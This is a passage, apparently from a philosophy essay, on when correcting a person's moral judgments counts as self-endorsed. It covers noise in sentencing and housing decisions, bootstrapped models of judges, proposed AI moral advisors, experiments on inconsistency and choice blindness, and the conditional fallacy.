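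When the researchers then asked people directly, about 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about or discussing it. These people accounted for about 17% of the changed ratings between the first two rounds, so they had changed their ratings hardly more often than anyone else. People may forget or not notice that they thought about something, but most of the changes do not seem to have been reasoned.

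This is good evidence about the group, but not about any one person. Suppose a woman opposes the transplant in the first round and supports it in the second and third. She may have changed her mind, or always supported it and made a slip in the first round. If all reversals were random slips, about half would follow her pattern, because the slip is as likely to be in the first answer as in the second. A man who goes from opposing to supporting and back again may have made one slip, or he may have been persuaded and then changed his mind back.

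Asking people the same moral question several times helps, because their answers can change. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of several hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks, varying only the order. In controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10 to 18% of the time. The standard deviation was 14 to 15 percentage points, about as large as the average, so some people must have changed far more often than others. People tended to change their answers more when they found the decision difficult and took longer over it.

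With ten answers from one person, we can look for a pattern. If the officer prefers the couple with the newborn nine times out of ten, the other answer is probably a slip. If she chooses each of two families five times, the order of her answers matters. By chance alone, five answers for one family followed by five for the other would come up only once in 126 such sets, so if we see that order, something probably happened to her between the fifth and sixth answers.

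But we can't tell from the pattern why her answers changed. She may have read a report about damp and newborn babies' lungs, or been won over by a colleague's argument. The couple may have been rude to her on the phone, or her manager may have pressured her. To tell these apart, we need to show her both sets of answers, remind her of what happened in between, and ask which she stands by. If she says that the report taught her something, she has changed her mind, and undoing the change would be a mistake. If she is embarrassed to find that she was still cross about the phone call, she will want her earlier answers back. We should hide which answers are the recent ones until she has chosen, since people may prefer whatever they said last, and ask her again on another day, since her endorsement could be a slip too.

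Boerstler and colleagues worry about this because developers train AI tools on people's moral choices, and if those people's answers are unstable, a tool could conflict with their values. A tool that learned equally from all ten of the officer's answers would learn her bad temper along with her views. If it kept only the first five, it would miss anything she had learned since.

She may also look at both sets of answers and be unable to say which is right, even after a night's sleep and with all the facts. Here her standards don't settle which of the two families needs the flat more. Neither set of answers is a slip or a change of mind, so there is no verdict of her own for a correction to restore.

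## What is gained by applying a judge's own policy without the noise

When the housing officer's standards do settle a case, asking her about it several times can both reveal and remove slips. How much this helps depends on what we compare her verdicts with.

### Five scores for one family

In *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, Kahneman (2021) uses a bathroom scale to explain two kinds of error. If its readings are too high on average, the scale is biased. If it gives different readings when you step on it several times in a row, it is noisy.

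Suppose the officer scores the couple with the newborn on five mornings, without remembering her earlier scores, and gives them 12, 16, 14, 17 and 16. The average is 15, which is also the score she stands by. The squared distances from 15 are 9, 1, 1, 4 and 1, which average 3.2. Her noise is the square root of that, about 1.8 points.

Now suppose that realists are right and the couple's true score is 17. Her errors are then −5, −1, −3, 0 and −1. The average error, her bias, is −2, and the average squared error is 7.2, which is 4 plus 3.2. The same sum works for any set of scores:

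mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Each error is the difference between a judge's score and her average score, plus the difference between her average and the truth. When we square the errors and take their mean, the cross term disappears because the differences from her average add up to zero.

If a program always gave the couple 15, her mean squared error against the true score would fall from 7.2 to 4. Against the score she stands by, it would fall from 3.2 to 0. The gain is 3.2 either way, and it would still be 3.2 if the true score were 3 or 20. So a realist who doesn't know the true score and an error theorist who doesn't believe there is one can both measure the gain.

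But a lower average squared error can still mean a worse decision for a particular family. Suppose a couple needs 16 points for a flat. The noisy officer gives them enough points on three mornings out of five, and the program never does. If their true score is 17, they qualify, yet the program always turns them down, even though its scores are closer to the truth on average than the officer's.

### Five tries at a yes-or-no verdict

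Suppose the officer must decide which of two families should get the last flat, and she reaches her own considered verdict 70% of the time. If she judges the case five times and goes with the majority, she reaches that verdict whenever at least three of the five judgments match it. The chance of exactly three matching is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 31%. The chance of exactly four is 36%, and of all five 17%, for a total of about 84%.

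Suppose her considered verdict on another pair of families is false, and she reaches it 60% of the time. A single try then gives the true answer 40% of the time, because of her slips. The majority verdict of five tries is true only about 32% of the time, and that of twenty-five tries about 15%.

For an anti-realist who measures the officer by her own standards, the majority of five tries is an improvement in both cases. For a realist, it is an improvement in the first case only if the officer's considered verdict there is true. Over many pairs, the realist cares how often the officer's standards favor the right family. If they do so 80% of the time, and she reaches her considered verdict 70% of the time on every pair, one try gives the true answer in 62% of cases and the majority of five in 70%. If they do so only 40% of the time, the figures are 46% and 43%. The break-even point is 50%,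 so a realist who thinks the officer's standards are right more often than not should want the officer to be consistent.

This arithmetic works only if the tries are independent and the officer reaches her considered verdict more than half the time. The tries aren't independent if she remembers her first answer and repeats it, or if she makes all five while tired at the end of the same bad afternoon. If a smell from the drain pushes her away from her considered verdict on most tries, the majority will go against it too.

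The gain is smaller for people who slip less. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's repeated dilemmas, people seemed to depart from their usual verdict about one time in thirteen. If someone with that error rate judged a case three times, the majority would differ from their usual verdict about one time in sixty.

### Sixteen crimes and 208 judges

Noise also appears when several people do the same job. Examples in *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) include two judges in one courthouse who give different sentences for the same crime, and one judge who decides differently in the morning and the afternoon. *Noise* divides the problem into three parts. Level noise is the difference between judges' averages, as when one judge is harsher overall than another. Pattern noise is the difference in how judges respond to particular cases, as when a generally lenient judge is hard on fraud. Occasion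 noise is the variation in one judge's decisions on the same case from day to day.

In 1979, interviewers gave American federal judges sixteen invented cases, each described by seven facts, such as the offender's age and criminal record. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) analysed the sentences given by 208 of the judges. The average sentence was 84 months in prison. Differences between the cases accounted for 45% of the variance in prison time, and differences between the judges' averages for 21%. The judges' averages had a standard deviation of about two and a half years, so coming before a harsh judge could add years to a defendant's sentence.

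The remaining 34% came from interactions, which include differences in the weight judges give the same fact. Clancy and colleagues traced 22.8% of the total variance to these differences, and half of that to disagreement over how much worse bank robbery is than fraud. For supervision after prison, the judge accounted for 55% of the variance and the case for 1%.

Any occasion noise in these figures can't be separated from the other variation, because each judge saw each case only once. Clancy and colleagues describe this kind of instability but did not measure it. The judges may also have hurried through the invented cases. Uhl, a doctoral researcher whose work a University of Cambridge article describes, worries that such surveys mistake inattention for real inconsistency.

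Only occasion noise consists of mistakes by a judge's own standards. A judge who thinks fraud ruins as many lives as robbery, and sentences accordingly, is following her standards, even though her sentences add to the noise in the court system. When interviewers asked the judges what they wanted each sentence to achieve, in most cases no single goal, such as deterring others or rehabilitating the offender, had a majority, so much of the variation in sentences probably came from disagreement among the judges.

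Some of these judges could still have endorsed a correction. Most federal judges thought unfair disparities existed at least to some extent. A judge who believes that a sentence should not depend on which judge imposes it has a reason of her own to accept guidelines, though she might prefer ones that match her own sentences. For a judge who doesn't believe this, guidelines replace her standard with someone else's.

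### A copy that beats the original

Asking the officer about every file five times would take all week. It is faster to fit an equation to her past scores and use it to score the new files. Psychologists call this "bootstrapping" and have tested it mostly on predictions, where they can check the answer later.

Suppose a manager rates job applicants by their test results, experience and references. We can find the weights that best predict her ratings from these cues, and separately the weights that best predict how well people go on to do the job. The "lens model", named after an idea of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, compares the two equations:

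*r*ₐ = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √((1 − *R*ₑ²)(1 − *R*ₛ²))

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected these correlations from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments.

| Term | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| *r*ₐ | How well the person's judgments match the outcomes | 0.55 |
| *G* | How well the predictions of the two equations match | 0.81 |
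| *R*ₑ | How well the cues predict the outcomes | 0.79 |
| *R*ₛ | How well the person's judgments fit her own equation | 0.80 |
| *C* | How well the leftovers match, meaning what each equation fails to explain | 0.05 |

If we replace the manager by her equation, it applies her weights perfectly consistently, so *R*ₛ becomes 1 and the second half of the formula disappears. The equation's match with the outcomes is therefore *G* times *R*ₑ, which averaged 0.64 in these studies, compared with 0.55 for the people themselves. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ slightly.)

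The copy gains by removing the person's inconsistency and loses whatever she knew that the equation left out. *C* reflects that knowledge. With the other terms at their averages, *C* would have to reach about 0.35 for a person to match her copy, but experts averaged 0.17. With the experts' averages for the other terms too, the copy scores about 0.50 and the expert about 0.48, a difference that hardly justifies building an equation. The copy's advantage also shrank when people had to find the cues themselves.

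These estimates come from the formula, and Karelaia and Hogarth say that only predictions on new cases can really test a copy. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reports such a test for a diagnostic task in clinical psychology. Goldberg built models of the clinicians, in some analyses from only a small set of cases, and then compared each clinician with his model on new cases. The models were generally more accurate than the clinicians they copied.

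Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that linear equations beat clinical intuition at predicting numerical outcomes even when their weights are poor, for example when every cue gets the same weight. A copy of a clinician's policy may therefore do well partly because adding up the right cues works for almost any sensible weights, and not because the clinician's own weights were good. So its success is not enough to conclude that the clinicians had good policies and applied them badly.

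### Testing a copy of a moral judge

Moral judgments have no later outcome to check them against. A realist thinks there is a correct score for the couple with the newborn, but she cannot look it up a year later, and an error theorist thinks there is no correct score. Of the five terms, only *R*ₛ can be calculated for the housing officer without first agreeing on moral truth. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, also found that copies did better against objective criteria than against subjective ones, so the figure of 0.64 is a poor guide to moral cases.

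The copy may represent the officer's standards better than she does on an ordinary day. Suppose her equation matches her scores with a correlation of 0.80, the average in the table. Some of the mismatch is noise, and some may be sensible policy that the equation is too simple to express. To separate them, we give her the same files again a month later. If her two sets of scores correlate at 0.70, the equation predicts her scores better than she does, and we have reason to think it is closer to her settled view. If they correlate at 0.90, her second set of scores predicts the first better than the equation does, and replacing her with the equation would remove more of her policy than of her noise.

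A consistent prejudice would pass this test. The officer takes two points off families from one estate, and a copy of her policy would do so even more reliably than she does.

### A second opinion at three in the morning

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, by Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, describes a six-step method that could be used to build a copy of the policy of the transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m.

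1. They ask members of the public and doctors which facts about patients should decide who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. They tidy up the answers, removing vague and repeated ones, and add features that ethicists have proposed.
3. They show the edited list to new participants to check it. This gives them features that people see as relevant, features that people see as irrelevant, and controversial ones. In early surveys most people ruled out race, religion and wealth, but disagreed about patients' criminal records and how many dependents they had.
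4. They invent pairs of patients whose features conflict, such as a younger patient who drinks and an older one who doesn't, and ask who should get the kidney. They do this because people are better at saying which features matter than how much each matters. Participants can also choose to flip a coin, which shows which differences are too small for them to care about.
5. A machine-learning program looks for the model that best predicts each person's choices, including how the features affect one another.
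6. They correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias.

In the last and most ambitious step, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would measure ignorance by giving people different amounts of information and seeing how their choices change. They would measure confusion by varying the number of features. If someone gives great weight to a patient's age when she sees nine features of each patient but not when she sees three, she may be confused by the longer list. To reduce bias, they would hide features such as race. Because a postcode can reveal race indirectly, they would also compare the chances of black and white patients who are otherwise alike. They present these as rough suggestions and say that they have not tested all of them.

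The surgeon still makes the decision. She trains the model in advance by judging hundreds of conflicts, presumably when she is alert. At 3 a.m. she picks a patient, then checks her choice against the model's prediction of what she would choose if she were not ignorant, confused or biased. If they match, she can be more confident, and if they don't, she has reason to think again or, if there is time, to call the ethics committee.

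Suppose the surgeon reaches her own considered verdict between two patients 70% of the time at night, the model reaches it 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree about two-thirds of the time, and when they do, their choice will match her considered verdict 95% of the time. When they disagree, the model's choice will match it about four times out of five. So if she has no time to think or call anyone, she has reason by her own standards to follow the model, which is a stronger conclusion than Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg draw. This conclusion depends on the model's 90% accuracy, which the hospital would have to measure against the verdicts she gives when rested. Boerstler and colleagues found that people often change their answers about kidneys, so some of the answers she gave to train the model will be mistakes too.

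The method also brings in standards from outside. Survey participants decide which features the model can use, and ethicists add others. If the surgeon believes that a patient's dependents matter but the final list leaves them out, the model will "correct" her whenever they change her decision. Starting from the public's list keeps Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg from imposing their own assumptions, as they intend, but it may impose the public's assumptions on the surgeon. Asking her to remove or add features before she starts training the model would fix this. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also propose combining many people's models into a model of a group, but a correction from that model would be self-endorsed only by someone who already accepts the group's authority.

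### The artificial moral advisor

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes an adviser that works mainly from the principles people give it, whereas the copy of the surgeon learns mainly from her verdicts. In one example, a man with an empty cup wants to protect the environment but doesn't know what the cup is made of or what happens to the rubbish from the bin in front of him. The software looks this up and tells him where to put the cup. If he cares about animals, it can find him a restaurant that serves only vegetarian food or humanely raised meat.

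In these examples the man lacks facts but hasn't made a slip, and the software supplies the facts that matter under his principles. It can also rank options by how well they meet his standards. If he can't state any principles, it asks what he thinks is right in different situations, infers rules from his answers, and stores them.

The adviser is consistent in that it always gives the same advice for the same principles, facts and request. An ordinary program can do this easily, though a language model may not. Giubilini and Savulescu also want the adviser to help with slips. They propose connecting it to sensors that detect a person's emotional state, so that it could, for example, suggest postponing an argument when low blood sugar may be making the person aggressive.

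Sometimes the advice will surprise the user. If he tells the software that he is a utilitarian, it may tell him to give most of his income to charity. Giubilini and Savulescu think this is useful because he can then give more, accept a milder version of the advice, or decide that he isn't a utilitarian. I think they are right, because the principle he typed in was only his first attempt to say what he accepts, and the advice shows him what it implies.

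Two parts of the proposal go beyond his own standards. Giubilini and Savulescu want experts to install "moral filters" so that the adviser would not, for example, recommend killing or stealing. They defend the filters by comparing them to the laws that liberal societies already enforce on everyone, whatever their moral views. That may be a good reason for a filter, but someone who thinks a starving man may steal bread would not regard the filter as correcting him. They also hope that the adviser will eventually develop people's moral codes and perhaps even become a "persuader", which would give it the same job as the officer's new manager.

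### What a copy leaves out

A model fitted to someone's past verdicts can misclassify a justified exception as an error. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that having five children may count in a patient's favour, but might not if he had abused them. A surgeon who gives him no extra weight for his children is following her standards more closely than a simple equation that adds weight for every child. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope that machine learning will capture more of these interactions between factors than people can, but do not expect it to capture all of them. The rarer an exception is, the fewer examples the model will have to learn from, and the more likely it is to misclassify the surgeon's good judgment as an error.

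We can't let the judge overrule the model whenever she feels that a case is special, because a tired judge may feel this about many cases. She could write down her reason for each exception and review it when rested, with the patient's name removed. If she still accepts the reason, it belongs in the model. This doesn't help at 3 a.m., when a kidney has to be allocated immediately. She then has to choose between the model and her judgment at the time, and either may misrepresent her own opinion.

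A copy of the housing officer's policy also preserves her old views. If she read a report last month about damp and babies' lungs and now gives more weight to damp, a model trained on her past five years of scores will treat her new scores as errors. Its scores will differ most from hers in the cases where damp matters most. Retraining it every week on her latest scores would capture her changes of mind, but also the effects of her bad weeks, so someone still has to ask her which changes she stands by.

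Some critics fear that people who depend on such tools will lose their skill at moral judgment and miss the tools' mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think these dangers are exaggerated, can be reduced, and matter less than the mistakes avoided. They compare a moral model to a GPS, which drivers trust over their own instincts. But a GPS isn't trained on its driver's choices, whereas a model of the surgeon is trained on her verdicts. If she comes to approve whatever it suggests, her new verdicts will repeat its old ones. The model will then seem to match her judgment perfectly, but it will no longer be a check on her. To prevent this, she should record her own choice before she sees the model's, as the surgeon does in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's example.

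The lens-model studies give little reason to prefer using the copy to train the judge, by showing her the weights she actually uses. Across 163 tasks in which people could learn by practice, Karelaia and Hogarth found that the match between people's judgments and the outcomes improved by 0.18 on average, or 44%. Telling people how the cues were really related to the outcome improved how well and how steadily they weighted the cues. There was no evidence that showing people their own weights helped.

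This is discouraging for a realist, because nobody can tell the officer the true weights for damp and overcrowding. But those studies scored people against an outside answer, and people with the wrong weights do not get closer to that answer by learning what their own weights are. The studies were not designed to test whether seeing her own weights would help the officer follow them.

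## Unnoticed inconsistency and what people do when they are shown it

If the housing officer scored every file five times and took the average, most of her slips would cancel out. A conflict between two of her settled judgments would remain, because she makes both repeatedly, even when she is rested. Each judgment may look sensible by itself, and she could go years without noticing the conflict if she never sees the relevant files on the same day.

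A slip usually comes with a clue about which verdict to drop. The officer, for example, had reason to doubt her 11 because she gave it late, when she was tired. If she made both conflicting verdicts in good conditions, she knows something has to change but has no such clue about what.

### The last flat

Suppose one flat is left and two families have the same score. In one family, a boy of sixteen has exams in June and shares a room with his mother and two sisters. In the other, a couple live in a similar room with their four-year-old. The officer gives the flat to the boy's family. She now accepts three things:

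1. Only need should decide who gets a flat.
2. The two families need a flat equally.
3. The boy's family should get it, because of his exams.

Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. She has three ways out, and could accept any of them:

- She can give up the third. She decides that exams are none of the council's business, perhaps after remembering that her own daughter has them this year, and she draws lots.
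- She can give up the second. She decides that having nowhere to revise is a kind of need that her scoring missed, and raises the boy's family by a point.
- She can give up the first. She decides that the good a flat would do also matters, and that the boy would gain more from moving in April than the four-year-old would.

These repairs have very different effects on the other files. If she draws lots, nothing else changes. If she counts exam revision as a need, every family with a child near exams gains a point. If she counts how much a flat would help, she may have to reorder the whole list, because some families would benefit far more than others who are just as badly off.

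Realists, error theorists and people with the other views can all agree that, by her own standards, she must give up at least one of the three judgments. But a particular repair is a self-endorsed correction only if something else she accepts favours it. If she looks through her old files and finds that she has always given points to children with nowhere to sleep or play, then counting revision as need continues what she already does. If she finds nothing like that, her choice is partly a new decision about what to value.

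She would be taking a risk if she kept whichever judgment fits the most old files, because those files reflect her prejudice against the one estate. She could make herself consistent by deciding that families from there deserve less.

### Breaking a rule one has chosen

Economists have run careful experiments on what people do in this position, using rules for choosing between lotteries instead of moral principles. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One was transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The officer broke this rule with her loop of three families. Participants had a reason to answer carefully, because a rule they picked might later determine which lottery they got. The list also included the reverse of each rule. For example,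 the reverse of transitivity was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. On average, about 85% of people picked each sensible rule and about 10% picked each reversed one.

Participants then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because they often lead people to break the rules. Participants who had picked a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, participants saw each rule they had broken beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave both unchanged.

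| Rules | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six sensible rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity only | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| All six reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

People treated their own choices as the mistake nearly half the time, and two times out of three when the choices formed a loop. This gives some support to the idea that people welcome such corrections. But one time in five they also changed their choices to fit a reversed rule, so some may have been obeying whatever rule was on the screen.

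People left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved. In a version where people had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves, they picked more rules and so faced more conflicts. They left 33% of the first conflicts unresolved, and 65% of the last ones. Fatigue may therefore be part of the reason people don't repair their inconsistencies, as well as a cause of slips.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data rule by rule. In only two of the six cases did they find that people reliably corrected themselves more towards the rule than towards its reverse. One rule was transitivity, and the other says that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. They then tested this second rule online with 451 new participants. On average, people who broke the rule changed 21% of the offending choices to follow it, compared with 7% for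 the reversed rule.

In the same experiment, 78% of participants said they wanted to follow the rule and 51% said they wanted to follow its reverse. These add up to 129%, so at least 29% must have said both. People can evidently endorse a principle without taking in its meaning.

Bayle and colleagues also faced the problem of which judgment to repair. In the original experiment, one choice between A and B could conflict with several choices from larger sets that also contained A and B. A participant could fix this by changing the one choice or all the others, so it was hard to tell which choice was the mistake. The researchers altered the lotteries so that each conflict involved its own pair of choices, but a participant could still restore consistency by changing either one.

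### Persuading people in both directions

In Slovic and Tversky's 1974 experiment, most people went on breaking a rule after reading an argument for it, but the experiment had only 29 participants and hypothetical stakes. A recent replication had 147 participants, who were paid according to their choices. The 60 who broke the rule at first saw an argument for following it, and the 87 who followed it saw an argument for breaking it. Afterwards, 32 of the 60 followed the rule and 33 of the 87 broke it, so the proportion who broke it stayed at about 41%.

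The experimenters might have concluded that people want to follow the rule once they understand it if they had tried to persuade only the rule-breakers, or the opposite if they had tried to persuade only the others. A manager who wants to know what the officer accepts should therefore give her the best case for each repair, not just the one he prefers.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had made the rules look better than they were, because almost any rule looks sensible next to a reversed one. The design also gave people who had never endorsed a rule no chance to say that they had broken it on purpose. Herweg and colleagues removed the reversed rules and let everyone reconsider all their choices. Among the violations with a clear interpretation, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

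One pair of their lotteries shows why somebody might break a rule on purpose. Both give a 20% chance of €30. The first also gives a 42% chance of €9, and the second a 38% chance, so by one of the rules everyone should choose the first. But a single draw settles both lotteries, and on some draws the first pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who dreads finding out that she missed the €30 may choose the second. If she still prefers it after seeing the rule, she is weighing something the rule leaves out, and she can reasonably drop the rule, as the officer could drop "only need should decide".

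Herweg and colleagues mostly chose lotteries that give people reasons like this, and Nielsen and Rehbeck chose lotteries that were likely to produce inconsistent choices, so we can't use either set of figures to estimate how often inconsistencies in ordinary life are mistakes. The rate may be different again for moral judgments. But the experiments do show that an inconsistency is sometimes a mistake by the person's own standards and sometimes a sign that someone has described those standards wrongly. We can't tell which by looking at the inconsistency alone.

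### Two trolley cases side by side

In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Bazerman and two colleagues (2017) presented people with a moral conflict of this kind. Most people who read the trolley cases separately approve of diverting the train onto one man but disapprove of dropping a man in front of it. The principle of double effect supports both verdicts, so one might expect people who saw the cases together to defend it.

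In fact, they tended to abandon it. Some approved of acting in both cases because five lives outweigh one, while others rejected acting in both because it is wrong to harm an innocent person. Two people who had agreed about both cases could therefore end up disagreeing about both, even though each had become more consistent.

Barak-Corren and Bazerman explain that people who compare options look for a principle they can state and would endorse on reflection. "Save the most lives" and "do no harm" are easy to state, but it is harder to state the principle that separates the two cases. When earlier researchers asked people to justify their different verdicts, a large majority couldn't.

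The comparison may have freed people from a distinction they had no good reason to draw. Or they may have held a standard they couldn't put into words, like the operative principles Mikhail studies, and given it up because they were asked to be consistent before anyone had helped them express it. In that case, the comparison made their judgments worse by their own standards.

We could get some evidence of whether people held the missing principle all along by explaining it and asking them again. They probably did if they return to their original verdicts and keep them for some weeks, and probably didn't if they understand the principle and still reject it. This test would be imperfect, since philosophers who know the principle well still give verdicts that vary with the order of the cases.

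Comparison can also change which features people notice. Barak-Corren and Bazerman describe research on two job offers. One pays $75,000 to everyone with similar qualifications, and the other pays the applicant $85,000 but others like her $95,000. People tend to like the equal offer better when they see each offer alone, but prefer the unequal one when they see both. The extra $10,000 is easy to see side by side. It may be what people really care about, or they may be forgetting how they would feel every payday about being paid less than their peers. If the officer compares two files, she may also give more weight to whatever is easiest to compare, such as the number of people in a room.

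### Giving less to the child with a name

Some people who resolve an inconsistency end up further from what they care about. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports field experiments on the tendency to give more to a single identified victim than to many victims described by statistics, even when the same money would help more people if it were spread out. After being taught or prompted to recognise this discrepancy, people gave less to the identified victim but no more to the others, so giving fell overall. The researchers said that "insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness" (quoted by the British Psychological Society).

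Suppose a woman would give £3 to a named child and £1 to help children she knows only as a number, and she also believes that all children matter equally. She can remove the conflict by giving £1, £2 or £3 in both cases, and her belief in equality doesn't settle which. If she also thinks she should do more for children in need, cutting the £3 to £1 replaces one inconsistency with another. If she thinks an advertisement manipulated her into giving £3, she may be glad to have cut the amount.

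The finding is now in doubt. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated two of the experiments with about a thousand people and imaginary donations. Their participants didn't favour the identified victim, so there was no bias for the lesson to remove. Imaginary donations are a weak test of generosity, but the replication is enough reason not to rely on the original result, and the woman's problem doesn't depend on it.

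Similarly, if the housing officer gives three points for a sick child and one for a sick grandmother, although she believes equally serious illnesses deserve equal points, she could raise the grandmother's points or cut the child's.

### Looking for a difference

A person accused of inconsistency can often point to a morally relevant difference between the two cases. In *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012), the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe a kind of reasoning in which someone notices that she has judged two similar cases differently, or felt differently about them, and looks for such a difference. If she can't find one, she has a reason to change her response to at least one of the cases. Campbell and Kumar think this reasoning regularly shapes people's moral thoughts and feelings, and can justify a change of mind.

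Peter Singer's argument about famine is a well-known example. Almost everyone thinks that a man should wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruins his clothes. Singer asks why the man needn't give the same amount of money to save a child abroad. Hardly anybody responds by deciding that the man may let the child in the pond drown, so in this case most people know which judgment they would never give up. But many of them look for a difference between the cases, such as the distance or the thousands of others who could also help the child abroad. Whether they find a good one depends on their other standards, and they have a financial motive to find one.

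Effron, Epstude and Roese (2024), in *Motivated Counterfactual Thinking and Moral Inconsistency*, explain how easily people can produce reasons for the verdict they want. They focus on what people imagine might have happened, and describe three points at which people's wishes can influence the result.

People can choose which alternative to imagine. Republicans tended to say the pandemic would have gone much better if Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, and Democrats tended to say much worse. People can also choose whether to treat the alternative as something that nearly happened. They judge a lie less harshly if they are asked to imagine how it could have been true, especially if the lie suits their politics. And they can decide how much the alternative counts. Among people who agreed that a catastrophic cyberattack had nearly happened while Joe Biden was president, Trump's supporters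 blamed Biden more than Biden's supporters did.

Most of these examples concern politics or people's own behaviour, where they want a particular answer. The officer has less at stake when she chooses between two families she has never met. But she may not want to admit to her manager that she broke her own principle, and she may say that she would have put the couple first if their child had been the one with exams. Effron and colleagues point out that nobody can rerun history to test such a claim. Her manager can come close, though, by waiting a month and then slipping into her pile an invented file about a couple whose sixteen-year-old has exams in June. If she gives it no extra points, she has reason to doubt her explanation.

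### Defending an answer they never gave

So far, I have mostly taken people's word for which repair they accept. A 2012 experiment by the psychologists Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gives us reason to be more careful. They asked people to fill in a paper survey about moral questions, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale. The survey was rigged so that when participants went back over their answers, two of the statements had been replaced by their opposites, while the ratings stayed the same. Someone who had strongly supported monitoring now seemed to have strongly opposed it.

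The researchers asked participants to explain their answers. Participants did not notice most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many gave clear, coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Psychologists call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

The participants may have trusted the paper more than their memories, as most of us would trust a bank statement. Also, 31% of them caught both changes, so people won't defend just anything. But the experiment greatly weakens two kinds of evidence that a correction is self-endorsed. If the officer says "yes, that's what I think" when she sees a score with her name on it, she may only be accepting that the score is hers. If she then argues well for it, she may be making the argument up on the spot, and might have argued just as well for a different score.

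We can measure how reliably her agreement picks out corrections that fit her standards by mixing invented corrections with genuine ones. Suppose half of the corrections her manager shows her fit her standards, and she accepts 90% of those. If she accepts only 10% of the rest, nine out of ten of the corrections she accepts will fit. If she accepts 60% of the rest, only six out of ten will, barely more than the five out of ten her manager started with.

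Nielsen and Rehbeck used reversed rules as a control in their experiments. When they tested a single rule online, people changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its reverse in 31% of conflicts too. In that test, changing choices to match the rule was therefore no evidence that a person preferred it to its reverse.

The manager has to choose the invented corrections without relying on the officer's approval, because he is testing whether her approval is reliable. He could use obvious cases, such as moving a family with a safe flat above one sleeping in a car. But she will reject those easily, so she will look more reliable than she would be on close calls, where she most needs help. For those, he could show her the same file twice, some weeks apart, proposing an increase one time and a decrease the other. If she agrees to both, neither agreement counts for much. He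 should tell her afterwards which proposals he invented, because she may have come to believe the arguments she gave for them.

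## Asking what a corrected judge would endorse: the conditional fallacy

If the housing officer's agreement is unreliable when she is tired, or when her manager has just argued for one side, we can ask what she would say in better conditions. The usual form of this test is:

*A correction is self-endorsed if, and only if, the judge would accept it if she were rested, attentive, informed and consistent.*

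The test works well for the couple with the newborn. If the officer were rested, she would drop the 11 and give them 15. Her sleep has no effect on how badly they need a flat, so we can imagine her rested without changing the need she is scoring.

The test can go wrong when a correction concerns the judge's own condition, because imagining her in a better state may change what we are asking about. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy.

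### Chameleons and squash players

Philosophers often define something by what would happen in a supposed situation. A substance is soluble, for example, if it would dissolve when placed in water. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, argued that many such definitions share a flaw that nobody had yet described clearly. He found it in the work of several philosophers of knowledge, including Roderick Firth, who devised the ideal observer. In ethics, he found it in Rawls's definition of "good", some ideal-observer theories, and some accounts of prima facie obligations (duties that hold unless outweighed).

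In *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, Suikkanen illustrates the flaw with a chameleon. Suppose we define a red thing as one that would look red to normal observers in good light. A shy chameleon sitting unseen on a leaf is green, but it turns red whenever anybody looks at it. By our definition the unseen chameleon is already red, because it would look red if someone saw it.

Ideal-observer theories can fail in the same way. In *Contractualism for Us As We Are*, Southwood considers a simple one, on which a person ought to do something if and only if she would want to do it if she were fully informed and fully rational. He tests it on Alma, a squash player adapted from an example by Gary Watson, who is such a bad loser that she can't shake a victorious opponent's hand without punching her in the face. A fully rational Alma would keep her temper and want to shake hands. The theory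 therefore implies that the real Alma ought to shake hands, when she obviously ought to go and cool off. In a shorter example from a 2006 philosophy blog post, *dispositions and counterfactual*, someone's ideal self would believe "I am ideal", but it doesn't follow that the real person ought to believe it.

Shope gave two versions of the fallacy. Roughly, in the first, the supposed situation changes the thing we are defining, as when an observer makes the chameleon red. In the second, it leaves that thing unchanged but interferes with the response we use to detect it. Suppose we define a shy man as one who would say he is shy if a stranger asked. A very shy man might be unable to answer, but he would still be shy.

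### Nothing to recheck

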